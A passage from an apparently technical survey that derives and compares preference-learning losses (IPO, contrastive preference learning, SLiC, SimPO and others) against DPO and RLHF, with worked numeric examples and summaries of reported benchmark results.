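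The argument extends to DPO by proof, without a new experiment. Suppose a DPO-trained policy gives long, cautious answers 60% of the time and short, confident ones 40% of the time. A developer edits the implicit reward so that long answers lose 1 point, then finds the best policy for the edited reward with β = 1. This multiplies the odds of a short answer by 2.7, so confident answers rise from 40% to 64%. The developer edited only the reward for length, but confidence also changed because the policy's short answers were the confident ones.

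Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true reward. The outcome also depends on the reference policy, which determines what the optimized policy will write. For DPO, the proof covers edits made directly to the implicit reward and tests that ignore a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, such as ranking accuracy. They expect the same limit to apply to methods that change the DPO loss or data and then retrain, but their proof doesn't cover these. A developer therefore needs to compare the policies before and after a correction, and to measure features other than the one the correction targeted.

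### Do useful scores imply scalar preferences?

The implicit reward predicts many new comparisons better than chance, so it carries usable information. But most of these tests can't show whether people's preferences come from such numbers, because the labels were themselves derived from numbers. UltraFeedback's labels come from automatic scores for each response, as Qi and colleagues explain. In the mathematics, network and SQL data, correct answers are labeled as better than incorrect ones. A scalar can therefore fit all these labels by construction.

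RMGAP doesn't test the assumption either, despite its varied preferences. Each prompt makes clear which style the person wants, and a scalar reward r(x, y) can depend on the prompt. It is harder for a scalar reward to handle two people who send the same prompt and want different answers.

Even with human labels, moderate accuracy would be consistent both with preferences that follow a scalar score and with preferences that don't. Suppose preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 90% of the time. A score that ranks them A, B, C agrees with 90% of the labels on the first two pairs and 10% on the third, or 63% overall. Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models achieved a similar 64.6% on new UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels did come from scalar scores. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated comparisons among at least three responses to the same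 prompt.

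## Identity preference optimization: average win rate as the quantity maximized

DPO and RLHF turn a win rate into a reward gap by taking the logarithm of the odds, which is why the gap becomes infinite when one response always wins. Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which skips the logarithm and uses the win rates themselves. They present it as a way to learn from preferences without replacing them with rewards for single responses. IPO still fits one number per response, but the number means something different from a Bradley–Terry reward.

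### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues begin with a more general objective. For a given prompt, the policy π writes a response y, and a fixed *comparison distribution* μ supplies an opponent y'. In practice, μ is whatever model wrote the responses in the dataset. The quantity to maximize is

average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any function that never falls as the win rate rises. It determines how much each improvement in the win rate counts.

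If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds that y beats y' are then r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' gives r(y) minus the average of r(y'). That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect the best policy.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. Let w(y) be the *average win rate* of y, the chance that it beats a response drawn from μ. The objective becomes

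average of w(y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With the identity function, raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds 0.23, while raising it from 99% to 99.6% adds only 0.006. With log-odds, each increase adds about 1.

Preference data can't determine which Ψ is right. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for a measure of a model's quality. It must rise with the win rate when there is only one prompt, one response and one opponent, and it must weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only the average of some increasing function of the win rate meets both conditions. The log-odds and the identity both qualify, so choosing between them requires a further argument. Azar and colleagues argue for the identity because it is bounded, which keeps the KL penalty effective even when one response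 always wins.

### Deriving the loss

In IPO's objective, w(y) takes the place of the reward, so the formula for RLHF's best policy applies:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z.

Write a(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and h(y, y') for the gap a(y) − a(y'). As in DPO, Z cancels from the gap, so the best policy satisfies

h(y, y') = (w(y) − w(y'))/β.

A developer who knew the average win rates could train the policy to match these gaps by minimizing

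average of [h(y, y') − (w(y) − w(y'))/β]²,

with y and y' drawn from μ. But the dataset contains only labels. Let I be 1 if y won and 0 if y' won. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in average win rates with this label:

average of [h(y, y') − I/β]².

The errors from the replacement cancel only when averaged over all pairs. For a single pair where y beats y' 73% of the time, the label averages 0.73, while w(y) − w(y') may be 0.2 or even negative. When we expand both squares, the h² terms are the same and the terms without h don't depend on the policy, so we only need to compare the averages of h · I and h · (w(y) − w(y')).

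The average of h · I has two parts, one with a(y) and one with a(y'). With y fixed, the label I averages w(y) over opponents, so the first part is the average of a(y)w(y). With y' fixed, the label is 1 when y' loses, so it averages 1 − w(y'), and the second part is the average of −a(y')(1 − w(y')). Since y and y' have the same distribution, the two parts add up to the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1).

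Multiplying out h · (w(y) − w(y')) gives four products. Two of them have the same average as a(y)w(y). The other two multiply the log-ratio of one response by the average win rate of the other, and because the responses are independent, each averages to the mean of a times the mean of w. The mean of w is ½, because two responses from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The total is again the average of a(y)(2w(y) − 1), so the two losses differ only by a constant.

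Each comparison can enter the loss in both orders, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. With h now meaning the winner's gap over the loser, the average is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, which leaves

IPO loss = [h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β)]².

The target for the log-ratio gap is 0.5 with β = 1 and 5 with β = 0.1. The target gap in implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is therefore always 0.5. On a pair with unanimous preferences, DPO keeps widening the gap, though more and more slowly, whereas IPO narrows it once it passes the target.

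### Two worked examples

Suppose there are only two responses, and the reference policy gives each with probability ½. If one of them, y, wins a share p of the comparisons, the targets for the two outcomes have opposite signs, and their average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is an implicit reward gap of p − ½. The best policy then gives y with probability σ((p − ½)/β).

| Win rate of y | DPO's reward gap | IPO's reward gap | IPO's share of y, β = 1 | IPO's share of y, β = 0.1 |
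|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 56% | 91% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 62% | 99.3% |

In the last row, the policy chooses y with probability σ(0.5/β). Raising β to 10 lowers this to 51%, close to the reference policy's probability, but DPO's optimum would still choose y every time.

The second example is the dataset in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each, which trained DPO to always answer A. If μ and the reference policy are both uniform, and a response's match against itself counts as half a win, the average win rates are 0.83 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C. With β = 1, exponentiating these win rates and dividing each result by their total gives a policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

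The labels lead to the same answer. Each of the three comparisons has a target gap of 0.5, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three targets can't all be met. IPO finds one number per response by least squares, and the squared error is smallest when A leads B by 0.33, B leads C by 0.33 and A leads C by 0.67.

Azar and colleagues' larger test used 1,000 responses that people like equally, so the best policy is uniform. They drew 1,000 random comparisons, and some responses looked like consistent winners or losers by chance. At every β they tried, DPO almost always gave one of a few lucky winners. IPO also overfit to chance results when β was small, but it approached the uniform policy as β grew. With 100 responses, IPO reached the uniform policy with a fraction of the comparisons DPO needed. This test favors a cautious method because there were no real differences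 in preference to learn.

### Conditions on the data

The derivation requires the two responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Datasets in which the winner comes from a large model and the loser from a small one break this condition. IPO's loss still has finite targets on such data, but the fitted numbers needn't be average win rates. The same applies if the comparisons cover only some pairs. If A beat B, B beat C, and nobody compared A with C, IPO would give A a lead of 1 over C. In a chain of ten such responses, the first would lead the last by 4.5, although two average win rates cannot differ by more than 1.

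The second condition is coverage. In Theorem 2, Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum if μ and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses. They also give a counterexample in which μ never produces one of three responses, and infinitely many policies reach the minimum. In the earlier example with a winner W, a loser L and an uncompared response U, IPO with β = 1 only requires W to become 1.65 times as likely relative to L. It doesn't determine how much probability goes to U, so the policies (49.8%, 30.2%, 20%) and (0.6%, 0.4%, 99%) have the same loss.

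Zhang and Ranganath distinguish IPO's objective from its loss. A policy that scores higher on the objective must have a higher average win rate or a smaller KL divergence, but a policy with a lower loss may have neither, because it may have moved probability to bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measured win rate instead of by loss.

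Most datasets have only one labeled pair per prompt. If the policy could set every probability separately, IPO would give each winner the same lead of ½, whether people preferred it narrowly or overwhelmingly. Any difference that reflects the strength of the preference has to come from the network generalizing across similar prompts.

### Does IPO avoid rewards for single responses?

In their abstract, Azar and colleagues describe the general objective as "expressed in terms of pairwise preferences" and say this lets it avoid substituting rewards for preferences. Others have repeated the claim, including *InSPO* (2025), which introduces IPO as a framework that avoids "replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards".

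Yet Azar and colleagues note when introducing IPO's objective that the standard way to optimize it would be RLHF with w(y) as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* starts from this view and defines IPO as RLHF with a different reward function, the average win rate against the reference policy. On this reading, IPO has a scalar reward, since w(y) is one number for each response.

IPO maximizes an average win rate, but it doesn't assume that scores for single responses generate people's choices. A Bradley–Terry reward is meant to predict every pairwise win rate, whereas an average win rate exists for any preferences, including circular ones. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, each has an average win rate of 50% against a uniform μ, and IPO correctly leaves the reference policy unchanged.

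IPO nevertheless optimizes a summary with one number per response, which discards information. In the opening section's example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 60%. Against a uniform μ, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.61, 0.50 and 0.39. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives about 61%, 61% and 72% for the same three pairs, but the averages are the same. IPO would therefore reach the same policy from the true win rates as from the fitted ones.

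With enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO and IPO rank responses by implicit reward in the same order but space them differently. The orders match because a higher Bradley–Terry score always means a higher predicted average win rate. If the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum, each response's predicted average there equals its true one, provided both responses in each comparison come from μ. With the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, IPO's best policy for these win rates is about (0.54, 0.29, 0.17), while DPO's is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10).

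One of Azar and colleagues' tests seems to contradict this. They gave both methods four responses and set β = 0.1. IPO favored a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favored one that beats a single opponent 99% of the time and loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% result. But if people compared all pairs equally often, the two responses' average win rates would be 69% and 50%, counting each response's win rate against itself as 50%, and DPO's exact optimum would rank the same response first as IPO's. The difference probably came from the sampled comparisons or the training run rather than from a difference between the two losses' exact optima.

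### A reward that depends on the opponents

The average win rate is between 0 and 1, so the earlier limit for bounded rewards applies. With β = 0.1, IPO's best policy can still make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A bounded reward makes β effective only if β is large enough. When *Explicit Preference Optimization* tested both methods with β = 0.00001, IPO, like DPO, ended up giving only one of the three possible responses.

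A response's average win rate also depends on μ, while its Bradley–Terry reward does not (apart from an added constant). Suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's. If nearly all the opponents are as good as B, A wins about 73% of the time and B 50%, a gap of 0.23. If nearly all the opponents have a reward 5 below B's, A wins 99.8% of the time and B 99.3%, a gap of only 0.004. With β = 0.1, IPO multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about ten in the first case but by only 1.04 in the second, even though people prefer A to B equally strongly in both.

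Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that changing μ can't change the order of IPO's scores if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that preferences follow a ranking in which, for any three responses, the top one beats the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the bottom one. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition. Without it, changing μ can change the order, which matters for the later discussion of preferences that no scalar fits. Under a further condition, moving μ toward better responses widens the gaps between scores. This further condition holds for the top responses when a few good ones compete and a long tail of poor ones loses to them all.

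This matters when developers train in rounds, using the latest model to write the next set of responses. As the model improves, μ shifts toward better responses. Many developers also update the reference policy, so each round starts from the previous result. In the example with A, B and C, one round of IPO with β = 1 makes A 1.4 times as likely as B. If the new policy became the reference each time, A would be 28 times as likely after ten rounds, even with μ fixed. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, with strict strongly transitive preferences, a model whose reference policy is completely replaced each round eventually always gives the top-ranked response. Mixing in a fixed reference policy prevents complete collapse, but the result can still come very close to it.

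They checked this by repeatedly applying IPO's formula to 4,924 strongly transitive sets of win rates derived from ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Each set covered four responses. The policies became nearly deterministic as β fell or the reference policy followed the current model more closely. These were calculations on small tables and involved no language model training. DPO has similar problems in their analysis, so a bounded reward doesn't by itself make repeated training safe.

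### IPO on language models

Azar and colleagues didn't test IPO on language models. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison since then, with the learning rate and β tuned separately for each of eight methods. IPO and DPO performed almost identically on most of the tests.

| Test | Model | DPO | IPO |
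|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, win rate | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests), win rate | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Six mathematics tests, average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% |

With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected win rate of the eight methods on AlpacaEval 2. On ArenaHard, another method did best.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* reports a worse result for IPO. Training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.0% to 13.3% with IPO and to 16.7% with DPO. The settings came from earlier work, with β = 0.5 for IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best value for a similar model was 0.001, which raises the target log-ratio gap from 1 to 500. The real difference may be smaller if the log-probabilities were divided by response length, which *Explicit Preference Optimization*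 notes people often do without stating it. A gap of 1 per token would be 300 over a 300-token response. Even so, IPO's lower score could reflect a poor choice of β more than a weakness of the method.

The tiny β also makes the close results in the table less informative about IPO's theory. A target of 500 would multiply the winner's odds against the loser by e^500. If training stops far below that, IPO pushes almost every pair with nearly the same force, and the limit on the gap has little effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why IPO, which was designed to restrain DPO, performs best at a setting that limits the gap so little.

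A bounded reward also can't correct a misleading pattern in the labels. If annotators favor longer summaries, those summaries also have higher average win rates. On the length-biased data of Fisch and colleagues, IPO and DPO both did significantly worse than training a policy to match the reward gaps given by explicit reward models.

Zhang and Ranganath tested the objective without IPO's loss by using reinforcement learning to maximize win rates directly. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of dialogues and used another model to judge which response was better. They compared the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds as choices of Ψ, each with four values of β. With the best settings, models trained with the identity and with the log-odds both won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model on Anthropic's dialogues, and about 67% on the other set. No choice of Ψ was consistently best.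 How well training had minimized its loss predicted the win rate better than Ψ or β did.

### IPO and the three questions

1. **Does the developer train a separate reward model?** No. IPO trains the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does, although a developer could instead estimate average win rates with a separate model and use reinforcement learning.
2. **Does training fit one number per response?** Yes. The number is again β log(π/π_ref). With suitable data, it equals the response's average win rate, up to a constant for each prompt.
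3. **Do the guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?** No. They hold for any preferences, but they require independent responses from one distribution, full coverage and a policy that can express the solution.

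## Contrastive preference learning: advantages in place of rewards

DPO and IPO treat a whole response as a single choice. A robot opening a drawer makes a long series of choices, and each one changes what it can do next. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for such tasks, CPL, and presents it as a way to learn a policy "without learning reward functions". CPL has no separate reward network, but it scores every action, and Hejna and colleagues prove that these scores form a reward function.

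### Comparing stretches of behavior

A *state* s is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot's arm and the drawer. An *action* a is the robot's next movement, and the policy gives each action a probability π(a|s). A *segment* is a run of consecutive states and actions. People watch two segments, which may start from different states, and choose the better one.

The theory assumes that each action has a hidden reward r(s, a) and that the best policy earns the highest total reward. CPL also assumes that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of optimal behavior rather than by the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced this model of choice, which is still debated.

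The *advantage* of an action measures how much worse it is than acting optimally from the same state:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

V*(s) is the total future reward from acting optimally in state s. Q*(s, a) is the total from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Acting optimally gives a total of −3. If the robot first steps away, it needs four more steps, and the total is −5. The step away therefore has an advantage, Q* − V*, of −2, while a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0.

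### From advantages to a loss

CPL changes the robot's goal slightly by adding a bonus of −β log π(a|s) to each action's reward, which favors policies that keep some randomness. The best probabilities at a state then maximize

Σ π(a|s) · [Q*(s, a) − β log π(a|s)],

where the sum runs over the actions and Q* includes future bonuses. This is RLHF's objective for one prompt, with Q* as the reward and no reference policy. The earlier formula for the best policy gives π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/β)/Z, and the maximum, β log Z, is V*(s). Taking logarithms gives

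A*(s, a) = β log π*(a|s).

A developer can therefore train a policy directly on the comparisons, using β log π(a|s) as the advantage. CPL adds up these scores over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β Σ₊ log π(a|s) − β Σ₋ log π(a|s)),

where Σ₊ runs over the steps of the preferred segment and Σ₋ over those of the other. (The general version gives later steps less weight, but Hejna and colleagues weighted all steps equally in their CPL runs.)

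Suppose a state has two actions, the best policy takes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 1. Their advantages are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61, a gap of 1.39, so the model predicts that the first action wins σ(1.39) = 80% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the same probabilities would imply a win rate of only 53%. Even the better action has a negative advantage, because V* includes the bonus for randomness, and always taking one action would lose that bonus.

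With β = 1, the score of a multi-step segment is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities. A segment whose two actions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a product of 0.16. A segment whose two actions each have a probability of 0.5 has a product of 0.25, so it should be preferred over the first 61% of the time.

Robot movements are continuous, and in their main experiments Hejna and colleagues computed log π(a|s) as minus the squared distance between the recorded movement and the policy's movement. Training thus moves the policy toward the movements in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones.

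### DPO as the one-step case

To add a reference policy, replace the bonus −β log π(a|s) with the KL penalty, −β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). The same derivation then gives

A*(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

If the state is a prompt x and the only action is a complete response y, each segment has one step, its score is DPO's implicit reward, and the loss is the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues give this reduction in their appendix.

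DPO's implicit reward is therefore an advantage, and the term β log Z that separates it from the original reward is V*(x).

When people compare two answers to the same prompt, V*(x) cancels, so judging by reward or by advantage gives the same preference. It doesn't cancel when two segments start in different states, but CPL can still use such pairs because it assumes that people judge each segment against what was possible from its own starting state. People should therefore prefer a robot that does the best it can from a hopeless position over one that wastes an easy chance.

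### The reward function inside the policy

According to Hejna and colleagues' Proposition 1, CPL always learns a *consistent* advantage function, meaning one that is optimal for some reward function. Their proof uses the learned scores themselves as the reward. If an action's reward is β log π(a|s), then a candidate policy π' earns, at each state, an average of

β log π(a|s) − β log π'(a|s)

over its own actions. This average equals −β · KL(π' ‖ π), which is highest when π' = π. The learned policy is therefore the best policy for a reward made of its own log-probabilities. V* is zero everywhere under this reward, so the reward and the advantage are the same number.

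CPL thus does without a reward function only in the sense that it trains no separate network for one. Hejna and colleagues themselves write that more data improves CPL's "implicit estimate" of the expert's reward. CPL's loss is better evidence that it fits a reward than Proposition 1, which holds for any policy, like the matching result for DPO. Minimizing that loss adjusts the scores to predict people's choices.

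A conventional reward model would learn much the same thing. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which uses CPL, points out that if people judge by advantage, a reward model that assumes they judge by summed reward will approximate the advantage function. It adds that maximizing this learned reward still leads to an equivalent best policy.

Storing the scores in a policy prevents one error. Adding a constant to every action's reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so the data can't rule out such a constant. If it is positive, it could encourage a robot to take longer over its task. CPL can't learn this constant, because the policy's action probabilities at each state must sum to 1.

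### Which rewards share one advantage function

Many different rewards lead to the same advantages. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, characterize all the rewards that share a given best policy. Without discounting of later steps, they are

r(s, a) = β log π*(a|s) + c(s) − E[c(s')],

where c can be any function of the state and E[c(s')] is its average over the states that may come next. In the one-step case there is no next state, so only c(s) remains. As Lamparth and colleagues note, this is the familiar constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

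Over several steps, c can also move rewards from one step to another. Suppose a corridor has a start, a middle and a goal. Each step forward leads to the next position, and turning away ends the attempt. With β = 1, two quite different rewards produce the same advantages.

| Choice | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, toward the goal | 0 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Start, turn away | 0 | 0 | −2.24 |
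| Middle, toward the goal | 2 | 1 | −0.13 |
| Middle, turn away | 0 | −1 | −2.13 |

Reward 1 is given only for reaching the goal, while Reward 2 is given for each step toward it and includes a penalty for giving up halfway. The best policy sets off toward the goal 89% of the time under either reward. If people judge by advantage, no number of comparisons can show which reward they have in mind.

CPL therefore recovers how much better one action is than another in a given state, taking their later consequences into account. It does not recover how much better one state is than another, or which steps bring the reward.

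This matters if the environment changes. Suppose someone blocks the corridor, so that going toward the goal from the start now ends the attempt. The best policy would go that way 50% of the time under reward 1, 73% under reward 2, and 89% if the old advantages served as the reward. If the person cares only about reaching the goal, the even split under reward 1 is correct. A developer who has only CPL's scores can't tell which of the three is right.

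### What limited data leave undecided

Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, CPL finds the best policy if people's choices follow the assumed model and the policy can express the solution. With limited data, CPL shares DPO's problems with one-sided comparisons and with options that nobody compared. In their example, people compare only the first two of three actions and prefer each equally often, so the policies (50%, 50%, 0%) and (10%, 10%, 80%) fit the comparisons equally well.

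Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1 to keep probability on actions in the data. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the losses of the two policies become 0.88 and 1.43, so training favors the first. The change also distorts the fit a little, since in the two-action example, where the first action wins 80% of comparisons, the best policy now takes it about 83% of the time.

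### Tests on robot manipulation

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. They let partly trained policies attempt each task 2,500 times and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. They then labeled preferences between segments using advantages from a policy that had learned to succeed every time. One dataset compared every pair among 2,500 segments, while a sparser one had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons.

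The main competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning on the recorded data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first imitates all the segments, then only the preferred ones. PPO also optimizes a learned reward, but it collected 3.84 million additional steps of experience, about 25 times the data CPL had. The table shows success rates with the densely compared data.

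| Task | SFT | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 66.9% | 70.6% | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| Button press | 21.6% | 16.2% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Door open | 63.3% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Drawer open | 62.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 83.6% |
| Plate slide | 41.6% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Sweep into | 51.9% | 60.6% | 55.3% | 70.4% |

CPL outperformed both reinforcement learning methods on five of the six tasks, though only narrowly on door opening. When the policies received camera images instead of exact positions, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks with dense comparisons, and the two were about level with sparse ones. In the image tests, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. CPL needs only a policy network, while P-IQL also needs networks for the reward and two kinds of future value.

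These results are good evidence that CPL can avoid much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning, but they don't show how people judge, because the labels were deliberately generated from advantages. To produce the labels, Hejna and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the advantage, including β log π(a|s). In theory the estimates should all agree, but in practice they didn't, probably because trained networks only approximate the optimal policy and its values.

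The results with real human preferences were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. For these tests, they also trained a second model to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used it to label more pairs. CPL outscored P-IQL by 109 to 89 on one hopping dataset, but P-IQL outscored CPL by 72 to 48 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels fit CPL's assumption poorly because one person had produced them by following preset rules.

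Cho and colleagues later obtained much worse results for CPL on the same six robot tasks. They used four datasets, two of which mixed recordings from policies of different skill. Across the 24 task-dataset combinations, CPL beat P-IQL once and SFT three times. Their labels may have been noisier than Hejna and colleagues', but they trained every method on the same labels. CPL's lead over reinforcement learning evidently depends on how developers collect and label the data.

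### Later extensions

Cho and colleagues blame CPL's poor results partly on its use of the optimal advantage, which assumes perfect behavior after each action. The recorded robot may have continued badly. Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), scores an action by Q^μ(s, a) − V*(s), where μ is the policy that produced the segment and Q^μ is the total reward if μ chooses all the later actions. They prove that this score equals

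β log π*(a|s) − β · (expected future KL divergence of μ from π*).

The same action can therefore get different scores depending on which policy took it. PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations, which supports the criticism, although P-IQL or SFT did best in ten. The new score is still a single number for each action, given the policy that took it.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models and adds a reference policy. The paper describes its method, RePO, as "regret minimization rather than reward maximization". *Regret* here is V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), the negative of PPL's score. Kim and colleagues prove that regret is the same for every reward in the class described above, so RePO doesn't require choosing among them. But regret is still a difference between two reward totals, and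 RePO puts it into a Bradley–Terry loss.

With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, RePO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.6%, compared with 23.9% for DPO. KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad, reached 34.7% and did better than RePO on ArenaHard. On mathematics, RePO beat DPO in eight of ten combinations of test and model size, but beat KTO in only four. Accounting for the source of the data seems to improve on DPO, but the tests don't show that regret is the best basis for a training method.

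Two other successors adapt CPL to difficult datasets. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, add labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Their method computes a segment's score from β log(π/π_ref), without training a separate model of reward or danger, then raises the scores of safe segments and lowers those of unsafe ones. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* uses contrastive preference learning where rewards are rare, to avoid errors in estimating future value.

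A different objection is that people may not know what optimal behavior looks like. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes only that judges can roughly predict how well the policy they are watching will do next. It collects several judges' votes on each pair of segments and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert them into a difference in total reward. The policy update uses these differences directly, so SP3O doesn't fit a separate score to each segment. Its theory still assumes that a hidden reward produces the votes.

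### CPL and the three questions

1. **Does the developer train a separate reward model?** No. In the tests with human preferences, however, Hejna and colleagues trained a second model to predict choices between segments.
2. **Does training fit one number per response?** Yes. CPL fits a number to every action, β log π(a|s), and the sum is the segment's score. With a reference policy and a single step, this is DPO's implicit reward.
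3. **Do the guarantees assume that people's choices come from such numbers?** The guarantee of finding the best policy does, since it assumes that summed advantages determine the win rates. Proposition 1 does not, because it holds for any policy.

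## SLiC, SimPO, ORPO and EXPO: losses without a reference model or without the rewriting

In its basic form, CPL scores an action by β log π, with no reference policy. Several losses for language models score whole responses in a similar way. Omitting the reference policy saves memory, because the developer no longer runs a second copy of the model, but it removes part of the argument linking DPO to RLHF. Among these losses, SLiC, SimPO and ORPO differ mainly in how they turn a response's log-probability into a score. EXPO keeps a reference policy but drops DPO's step of rewriting a reward as a policy. Its developers say it needs no implicit reward.

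### One pair under four losses

Suppose the winning response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the losing response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −12. The winner's tokens are more likely on average, but the winner as a whole is less likely because it is longer. Under the reference policy, the winner's log-probability is −24 and the loser's is −11.

Let |y| be the number of tokens in a response y, and let p(y) = exp(log π(y)/|y|) be the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Here p is 0.37 for the winner and 0.30 for the loser.

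| Loss | Score of a response | Winner | Loser | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | β log(π/π_ref) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.47 |
| SLiC, margin 1 | log π | −20 | −12 | 9 |
| SimPO, β = 2, margin 1 | β log π / \|y\| | −2.0 | −2.4 | 1.04 |
| ORPO | log(p/(1 − p)) | −0.54 | −0.84 | 0.55 |

The table leaves out the fine-tuning terms in SLiC and ORPO. Each score depends on a single response, and each loss in the table depends only on the difference between the two scores. Dropping the reference policy changes the score that training fits, but the score is still a single number for each response.

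### SLiC: a fixed margin

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a method called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) to human preferences. The loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The first part is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the margin δ, which the paper sets to 1. The second part, weighted by λ, is ordinary fine-tuning on a good response y_ref, such as a human-written summary. It replaces the KL penalty, which had performed about equally well in earlier tests.

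Because of the margin δ, the best gap in log-probability under SLiC doesn't depend on how strongly people agree. Suppose y wins a share q of its comparisons with y', and its log-probability is higher by g. For g between −δ and δ, the average of the first part of the loss is q(δ − g) + (1 − q)(δ + g), which falls as g rises if q is above one half. Beyond δ, only the comparisons that y' wins contribute, and they make the loss rise with g. A gap of δ therefore minimizes this part whether y wins 51% of the time or always. SLiC doesn't predict win rates, so it needs no Bradley–Terry model, and unanimous labels don't push the gap to infinity.

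Zhao and colleagues trained one version of SLiC directly on human comparisons. For the others, the fine-tuned model generated eight summaries of each Reddit post, and a second model picked winners and losers. The second model was either a reward model, which scored one summary at a time, or a *pairwise ranker*, which took two summaries together and output "A" or "B". Because the ranker doesn't give each summary a score, it could represent circular preferences, where the first summary beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Its choices matched human preferences in 73.2% of comparisons, against 71.3% for the reward model.

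With the ranker's labels, SLiC's summaries beat human-written ones about 86% of the time, compared with about 83% for the other versions, but the same ranker judged these comparisons. When people judged, the ranker version beat a larger RLHF model 66% of the time, and the reward-model version beat it 56% of the time, a lead that was not statistically significant. In either case, the trained policy still had one score per response, its log-probability.

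### SimPO: the average log-probability as a reward

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss that uses the average log-probability, which they call an implicit reward:

loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w)/|y_w| − β log π(y_l)/|y_l| − γ).

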